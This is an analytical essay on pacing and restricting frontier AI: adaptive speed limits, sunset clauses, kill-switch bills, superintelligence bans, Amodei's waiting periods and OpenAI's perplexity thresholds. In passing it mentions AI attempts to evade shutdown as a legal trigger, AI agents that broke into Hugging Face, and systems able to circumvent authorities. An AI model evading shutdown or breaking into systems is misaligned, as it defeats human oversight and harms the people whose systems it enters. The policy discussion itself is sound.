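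The best way to enforce such a policy is less settled than the case for testing. An earlier version of the paper, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found mandatory testing or approval insufficient and favoured combining testing with liability for harm. The 2026 version covers irreversible releases only briefly, recommending that the regulator allow those that look worthwhile on existing evidence and forbid the rest.

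### A fixed limit when the regulator knows less

In these models, the regulator knows how learning works. Koh and Sanguanmoo drop that assumption in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). They favour free development up to a fixed limit and a prohibition beyond it, with the developer paying only a fixed fee to take part.

Below the limit, the regulator can rely on the developer to respond to bad news. If the news is bad enough to stop a developer that cares too little about harm, society would want it to stop too. Charging the developer for each extra step could make it stop when society would benefit if it continued.

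The limit protects society from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and each step has a 10% chance of exposing the danger if it exists. The developer will take another step if the chance of danger is below 25%, but society would want it below 5%. If nothing goes wrong, the chance falls below 5% only after 15 steps, all of which the developer will have taken against society's wishes. This pattern is most likely when the harm would be rare and extreme, as in a pandemic or a market crash, because people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.

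### How a speed limit works

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds time as a second source of learning. In each period, the developer can raise the scale of the technology or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. A larger scale reveals some facts, and time reveals others even if the scale stays the same. Some side effects might appear only after both wide use and several years. The developer knows everything the regulator knows and perhaps more. It gives less weight to harm or more weight to gains than society does, and the regulator need not know by how much.

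The regulator first works out how large it would make the technology in each period if it ran the developer itself, using only what it has learned by then. It then makes this plan a ceiling. The developer may go more slowly without penalty, but not faster. The ceiling can rise quickly after good news and stop rising after bad news.

According to their first theorem, this adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer knows and however strongly it favours risk. No policy can guarantee more, because the developer may know no more than the regulator, in which case nobody could improve on the regulator's own plan. A better-informed developer can't make the result worse. It can depart from the plan only by going more slowly, and because it is keener on risk than society, anything that persuades it to slow down is an even stronger reason for society to want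 it to. The same is true if it slows down to wait for more information.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to the policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee. Any other policy with that guarantee must have the same ceiling, must not penalise the developer for reaching it, and can differ only by rewarding the developer for going faster below it. The regulator would later want to cancel such a reward, because it could tempt the developer to ignore bad news that only the developer has.

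The results still hold if time also lets people make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws.

### A three-period example

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. In each of three periods, full-scale use brings a benefit of 50 if the technology is safe and a harm of 600 if it is dangerous. Benefit and harm are proportional to the scale of use, which can never be reduced. A period of research without any use has a 20% chance of revealing the danger, if there is one. Use at a tenth of full scale raises that chance to 60%, and use at half scale or more raises it to 100%.

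The moving cap in the table allows a tenth of full scale in the first period, half in the second and full scale in the third. If a danger becomes known, the cap stops rising.

| Policy | Total if safe | Average total if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start at full scale | 150 | −1,800 | −45 |
| One-period pause, then full scale unless research exposes a danger | 100 | −960 | −6 |
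| Permanent cap at a tenth | 15 | −180 | −4.5 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving cap | 80 | −372 | 34.8 |

The moving cap does better than any other sequence of these scales. It gives up nearly half the benefits if the technology is safe, but it avoids about four-fifths of the harm a free start would cause if the technology is dangerous.

A developer that bore only a tenth of the harm would choose full scale at once, because it would expect to gain 117. Under the moving cap, its private knowledge can still help society. If it discovered that the technology was 90% likely to be dangerous, it would stop voluntarily, because it would lose 4.9 on average from even a period at a tenth of full scale. Society would lose 53.5 from the same period, so it would gain far more than the developer from stopping.

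If the developer already knows that the technology is safe, the moving cap loses society 70 and its guarantee brings no benefit. The regulator can't simply trust a developer that claims to know this, because a less certain developer would have good reason to claim the same.

### What the regulator needs to know and do

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems protect a regulator that knows little about the developer, but not one that is wrong about the danger. In the example, the same method would lead a regulator that put the danger at 2% to allow full-scale use immediately, and one that put it at 20% to never allow any use. The regulator also has to know how much society values the benefits and fears the harm, so a speed limit doesn't settle the disagreement between Amodei and the supporters of the draft treaty.

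The regulator must be able to observe the technology's scale, which is difficult for AI. Suppose the regulator wants effective training scale to double each year, while algorithms become three times as efficient each year. It then has to cut the permitted FLOP by a third every year, even though it is allowing progress.

Enforcement has to be strict, because a developer will pay a small fine to go faster. The model also has only one developer and one jurisdiction. With several developers, each might stay below its own ceiling while their combined use did far more harm than the regulator intended. Foreign rivals can also change the best ceiling. If they would cause half of the harm in the example whatever the government did, and the government learned nothing from them, the best starting scale would rise from a tenth to a half. Guerreiro and colleagues also study a single country, and they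 call international cooperation essential when harm crosses borders.

Time-consistency also offers limited protection. It means that a single regulator would not want to abandon the policy, but several bodies may have to agree before a cap can rise, as under the draft treaty. If the cap in the example might never rise above a tenth, it is better than a permanent ban only when its chance of rising as planned is above about 11%. Legislators would have to write the planned increases into law in a way that others could not easily block.

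Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and whether AI needs them yet. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature, because people had learned a great deal from larger models, which had not caused significant harm.

### If harm arrives suddenly at an unknown scale

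Small steps are useful in the speed-limit model because harm grows smoothly with scale, so a dangerous technology does less damage at a small scale. But a technology might instead be harmless up to some threshold and catastrophic beyond it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a threshold lies within the next ten steps, and that it is equally likely to be at any of them. A developer that takes all ten steps has a 10% chance of catastrophe, whether it takes them in a week or over ten years. A run of safe steps also gives the developer no reason to think that the next one is safer than the first. After five safe steps, the chance that a threshold lies in the remaining five has fallen to about 5%, but the risk of the next step has risen slightly, from 1% to about 1.05%.

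Going slowly reduces this risk only if people use the time well. If the developer waits a year before each step, and each year of research has a 20% chance of finding the threshold, that research lowers the total risk from 10% to about 3.6%. Slow steps can also help if crossing the threshold does limited damage at first, because the developer can stop soon afterwards instead of going far beyond it, but this doesn't help if the first crossing kills everyone.

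A regulator that fears a sudden catastrophe needs a cap on how far the technology can go, set below the lowest plausible threshold for catastrophe. It can still limit how fast the technology advances below that cap to control harms that grow gradually. It should raise the cap only when research on smaller systems, or better safeguards, gives it reason to think the next step is safe, and not just because earlier steps caused no disaster.

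## Can a restriction be written so that it can be lifted?

It is hard to write a law that lets a regulator raise a cap only when research gives it good reason to, because legislators have to settle what counts as a good reason, who judges it, and what happens if the judges disagree. Their choices affect both q, the chance that the government lifts a needless cap, and w, the chance that it lifts a cap on a dangerous technology. A well-written clause makes q high and w low.

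### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This shifts the burden of proof from people who want to lift a restriction to people who want to keep it, who now have to win a vote. The clause fails if legislators renew the law out of habit, or if the law is still needed but they can't agree on a renewal in time.

An expiry date seldom ends a public body. Since 1977, most Texas state agencies have faced abolition about every twelve years unless the legislature renews them. In roughly 500 reviews, legislators abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or moved about 50 more. About 8% of reviews therefore ended in outright abolition, close to the 10% per decade that Berry and Howell found for federal programmes in general.

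Some laws with expiry dates lapse, while others are extended or made permanent. In 2001 the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, with 16 surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on another extension. Britain's "temporary" anti-terrorism law of 1974 lasted until Parliament replaced it with a permanent one in 2000. But the American ban on assault weapons lapsed on schedule in 2004, although polls found that most people wanted to keep it. These are famous cases and may not be representative, but evidence about the law's effects did not clearly decide the outcome in any of them.

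Giving a restriction a short term does not help if renewal is easy. Congress attaches its ban on trials with edited embryos to annual spending bills, so the ban would expire each year without renewal, but Congress has renewed it every time.

A limit on regulators can also have an expiry date. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

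### Reviews and adjustable thresholds

A scheduled review requires someone to examine the evidence at set times, but the restriction stays in force unless someone then acts. Those who want a change still bear the burden of proof. When these reviews fail, it is usually because everyone ignores the report.

Legislators can prevent this by making the reviewers' advice take effect by default. The United States had more military bases than it needed in 1988, but Congress knew that its members would each defend their own. From that year, it let independent commissions draw up lists of bases to close. Each list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole of it, and Congress rejected none of the five. A compute cap could work the same way, with an expert panel's recommendation becoming law after a few months unless the legislature voted it down.

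A legislature can also let an agency change a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change that number unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Winter and Bullock favour such definitions because agencies can update them faster than legislators can amend a statute.

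The agency then has to justify each change, and its incentives may be poor. Officials get blamed for disasters they allowed but rarely for treatments that were never developed, so they may be slow to loosen a limit. If they rely on the industry for information and later jobs, they may be too quick to loosen it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a related objection to Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He called the regulator the plan's single point of failure because Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

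### Triggers

A trigger starts or ends a restriction when specified evidence appears. Its wording determines who must prove that the condition has been met, and therefore whether the restriction applies when the evidence is unclear.

Since 1976, California has barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government approves a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Almost fifty years later, the country still had no permanent disposal site, largely because of political opposition to the one planned in Nevada. Wisconsin had a similar law, but its legislators repealed it in 2016 without waiting for a site. So a condition for lifting a restriction can keep it in place for reasons that have little to do with the danger, and it can't stop a later legislature from repealing the restriction before the condition is met.

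Some triggers are political events rather than new evidence. Sanders's data-centre bill in the U.S. Senate would keep its moratorium in place until Congress passed laws on AI safety reviews, workers' protection, community approval and the environment. A dispute over electricity prices could prolong the moratorium even if researchers showed that AI was safe.

### Powers held in reserve

A government can also create a power and leave it unused. Companies then carry on as usual, and the government has to show that there is an emergency before it uses the power. A US House bill would let the Homeland Security secretary shut down or slow a dangerous AI model. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, lists possible triggers, including an AI's attempts to evade shutdown and conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

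In Britain, 11 MPs supported a similar power over data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills, and could challenge an order in the High Court. The government has since rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

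Reserve powers fail when harm spreads before there is enough evidence to use them. A trigger of ten deaths works for harm that starts small, but it would come too late for a pathogen that was already spreading. Switching off AI systems also cannot recall model weights that have already been published. The drills would be useful even if no minister ever used the power, because they would show which services could not cope without AI.

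### Easy to lift for good reasons, easy to lift under pressure

Most of these devices work by changing who has to agree before a restriction ends. That helps people with bad reasons for ending it as well as people with good ones.

Suppose two legislative chambers and a president each judge the evidence separately, and each is right 80% of the time. Under a law with no end date, all three must agree to lift the cap. Under a sunset clause, the cap ends unless all three agree to keep it. A third rule lifts the cap if any two agree to lift it. The table applies these rules to the worked example, where the cap is worth 85.5q − 50w if the danger is 5%.

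| Rule | Chance of lifting if safe (q) | Chance of lifting if dangerous (w) | Value at a 5% danger | Value at a 10% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | 51% | 1% | 43 | 41 |
| Sunset clause | 99% | 49% | 60 | 32 |
| Any two of the three | 90% | 10% | 71 | 62 |
| No cap | – | – | 45 | −10 |

If the chance of danger is 5%, the sunset clause turns a cap that is slightly worse than proceeding into one that is clearly better. At 10%, the cap with no end date is better than the one with a sunset clause. Lifting a cap on a safe technology gains 90 and lifting one on a dangerous technology loses 1,000, and the clause raises the chance of lifting by the same amount in either case. The clause is therefore worth having only if the technology is at least 11 times as likely to be safe as dangerous, which means a chance of danger below about 8%.

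The two-out-of-three rule does best because one body's mistake can't decide the result. But this advantage depends on the bodies making mistakes independently, and commercial or military pressure would affect all three at once. If pressure gave each body a 50% chance of wanting to lift the cap on a dangerous technology, the two-out-of-three rule would lift it half the time. With a 10% chance of danger, the law with no end date would then be the best of the three. A government that fears a large danger and strong pressure has good reason to make its restriction hard to lift, and to accept that it may last too long.

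A company's own rules are the easiest to lift, because the company decides alone. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. She also reports that Astra's testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

### What would end the proposed bans?

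| Proposal | What it would stop | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence, and systems with "precursor" traits | Repeal |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems trained on 10^25 FLOP or more | A new department with a full staff and clear rules |
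| UK bill | Superintelligence; it would also restrict precursors | Repeal, for the ban itself |
| Amodei's principles | Training or use of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities | Better safeguards |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build its successor | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends them |
| OpenAI's limits | Models beyond agreed capability thresholds | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

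The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. This puts the whole burden of proof on developers. The signatories didn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure public support. Asking for public consent is reasonable when everyone bears the risk, but a second condition makes a needless ban harder to end. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of being met for a technology that really was safe, the chance of meeting both and ending the ban would be 49%.

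The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. But staffing the department and setting rules would not provide evidence about safety. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

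The bill's definitions have also changed. In an early summary by Sanders and Casar, it covered AI that matched people across many tasks. According to Stan, the bill they introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It also forbids any system with one of six precursor traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

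Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that existing models already qualify, because the sponsors said that today's AI can automate research and hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. If that reading is right, companies would have to remove those abilities or withdraw the models, even if they could prove the models were harmless. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

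The UK bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). An advantage of this definition is that if the authorities learned to control a system reliably, it might no longer count as superintelligence, and the ban would stop applying to it without a vote. But nobody could easily test whether the authorities could control a system before it was built.

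ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill, describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

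### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline for legislation would limit AI in stages. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train and use internally as well as those they release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor. Finally, the government could stop a company from training or using a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

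The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models without human involvement. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait six, however fast AI could build them. The wait would therefore restrict companies most when self-improvement was fastest. If work on the successor stopped during a 90-day wait, progress would slow by a fifth when each generation took a year to build, and by three-quarters when each took a month.

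However, the wait limits only the number of steps, not their size. It also needs a definition of a new model, because a company could improve one model continuously. The wait ends automatically, and although a qualified agency could extend it, the agency would have to find a reason within 60 to 90 days. The developer would not have to prove anything.

Enforcement would depend on the evaluators inside the companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that nobody can observe the rate of self-improvement from outside, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The commentator thezvi supports the principles but doubts they can be enforced. He thinks companies could easily game risk reports and says the evaluators have so far received less access than the companies promised.

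The fifth principle is the most important because it ties progress to evidence and puts the burden of proof on the developer. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds and the safeguards.

Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of these rules to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. That wait would still allow 26 generations a year. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. It will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress to start training.

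### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, but it suggests a specific measure for the thresholds. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text or code it has not seen.

At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂, … p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that did come next, then

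log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI published its models' scores on code from its own systems, along with the abilities that appeared at each level. The table uses the figures in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The logarithms are assumed to be natural, as is usual.

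| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects major new abilities but does not know which |

A fixed FLOP cap allows more capable models as algorithms improve. A fixed perplexity limit avoids this problem because better algorithms also lower perplexity. Developers track perplexity during training, so they could stop at the limit.

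Pachocki admits four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, progress will seem to slow, although each small improvement in the score may represent a larger gain in intelligence.

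Perplexity's most serious weakness as a cap is that it leaves out later training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, despite being released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have stopped very little of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, which included the development of reasoning models. A perplexity limit would have to be combined with other limits.

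The problem of comparing scores is easier to solve. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns that a developer can lower the score by changing the model's vocabulary. Suppose one company divides a text into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.8. A rival that divides the same text into 800 longer tokens, and predicts the whole text equally well, would score 1.0. Calculating the score per byte instead of per token would remove this difference. Microsoft has already tested one of its models on OpenAI's data with the same tokens, and the model scored 0.819.

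Pachocki has not yet proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He would keep each limit in place until developers reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he has not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Until he does, developers could use the measure to decide when to stop, but not to judge when they could safely continue.

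### Would a slower pace remove the danger?

Prohibitionists object that pacing leads to the same dangerous technology a little later. Sanders said that when people are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar answered Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi argues that every plan he knows of, except not building superintelligence, either hands power to AI or is at least as bad.

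Amodei replies that people can build AI safely, and that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't explain how it would find out. A better reply is that his fifth principle already allows a ban, because the government could stop the next model indefinitely if adequate safeguards never arrived. The disagreement would then be mainly about how much proof to demand. But the objection succeeds against the waiting period, which ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, so a company could observe every wait and still build a system that nobody could control.

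A ban has a similar gap if only one country adopts it, since the danger could still come from abroad. Sanders and Casar recognise this and would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban.

### Who gains from the rules?

Critics of pacing also suspect the companies' motives. Le Pogam thinks that regulating frontier developers would let the leading companies write the rules and then shut others out. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in the 1970s that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times complained of "regulatory monopolies". Alberto also mentions the suspicion that Amodei was advertising his company before its stock market debut.

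Some details of Amodei's proposal count against this suspicion. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. The burden would fall mainly on frontier companies, and limiting them gives their rivals time to catch up. The complaint from China has more substance, because Amodei wants tighter export controls that would help the United States keep its lead. That might make China less willing to join an agreement.

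A licence protects existing companies more than a limit does. Once a company has an expensive charter, it has a reason to defend the system that keeps competitors out, so the charge of protecting existing companies applies at least as strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill. This incentive can also make repeal less likely, because the companies best able to show that a restriction is unnecessary may be the ones that profit from it. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving smaller companies and independent researchers the right to present evidence for lifting a restriction.

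### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock would avoid most of these difficulties by restricting very little for now. In *Radical Optionality*, they assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will eventually have to regulate it and will need a long time to build the capacity to do so.

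They therefore want governments to start building that capacity now. AI companies would report on their frontier models, and employees could safely disclose dangers to officials. Governments would learn to test models before release, share information with their allies and set voluntary standards for protecting model weights. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the main cost to fall on taxpayers. The government would pay a small sum to keep the option of regulating later, which applies the idea of quasi-option value to the state itself.

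The plan depends on having enough time between clear evidence of danger and irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock warn that governments will probably be too late if they wait for unmistakable evidence before building capacity. The same could be true of restrictions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. If ten years of progress took one year, five years of progress would happen in the six months a government might need to pass and enforce a law.

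How much time a government needs to act depends partly on its legal powers. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. A reader replied that no law allows this, and that Congress would take too long to pass one. If the reader is right, an inspectorate without a law behind it could detect the danger but could not make companies slow down. Preparation should therefore include giving the government the legal authority to impose a cap, even if it does not use it yet.

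In the worked example, let s be the chance that a well-prepared government notices the danger and withdraws the technology in time. Ignoring the cost of preparation, proceeding is worth 45 + 50s at a 5% danger. This is always better than a cap with no end date, which was worth 43. It is better than a cap under the two-out-of-three rule, which was worth 71, only if s is above about 53%. At a 10% danger, s would have to be above about 72%. A government might well achieve that for gradual harms, but not for published weights.

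Preparation also benefits a government that does impose a cap, because better tests and reporting would help officials judge when to lift it. If each of the three bodies were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, the value of a cap under the two-out-of-three rule would rise from 71 to 82 at a 5% danger, and from 62 to 76 at a 10% danger.
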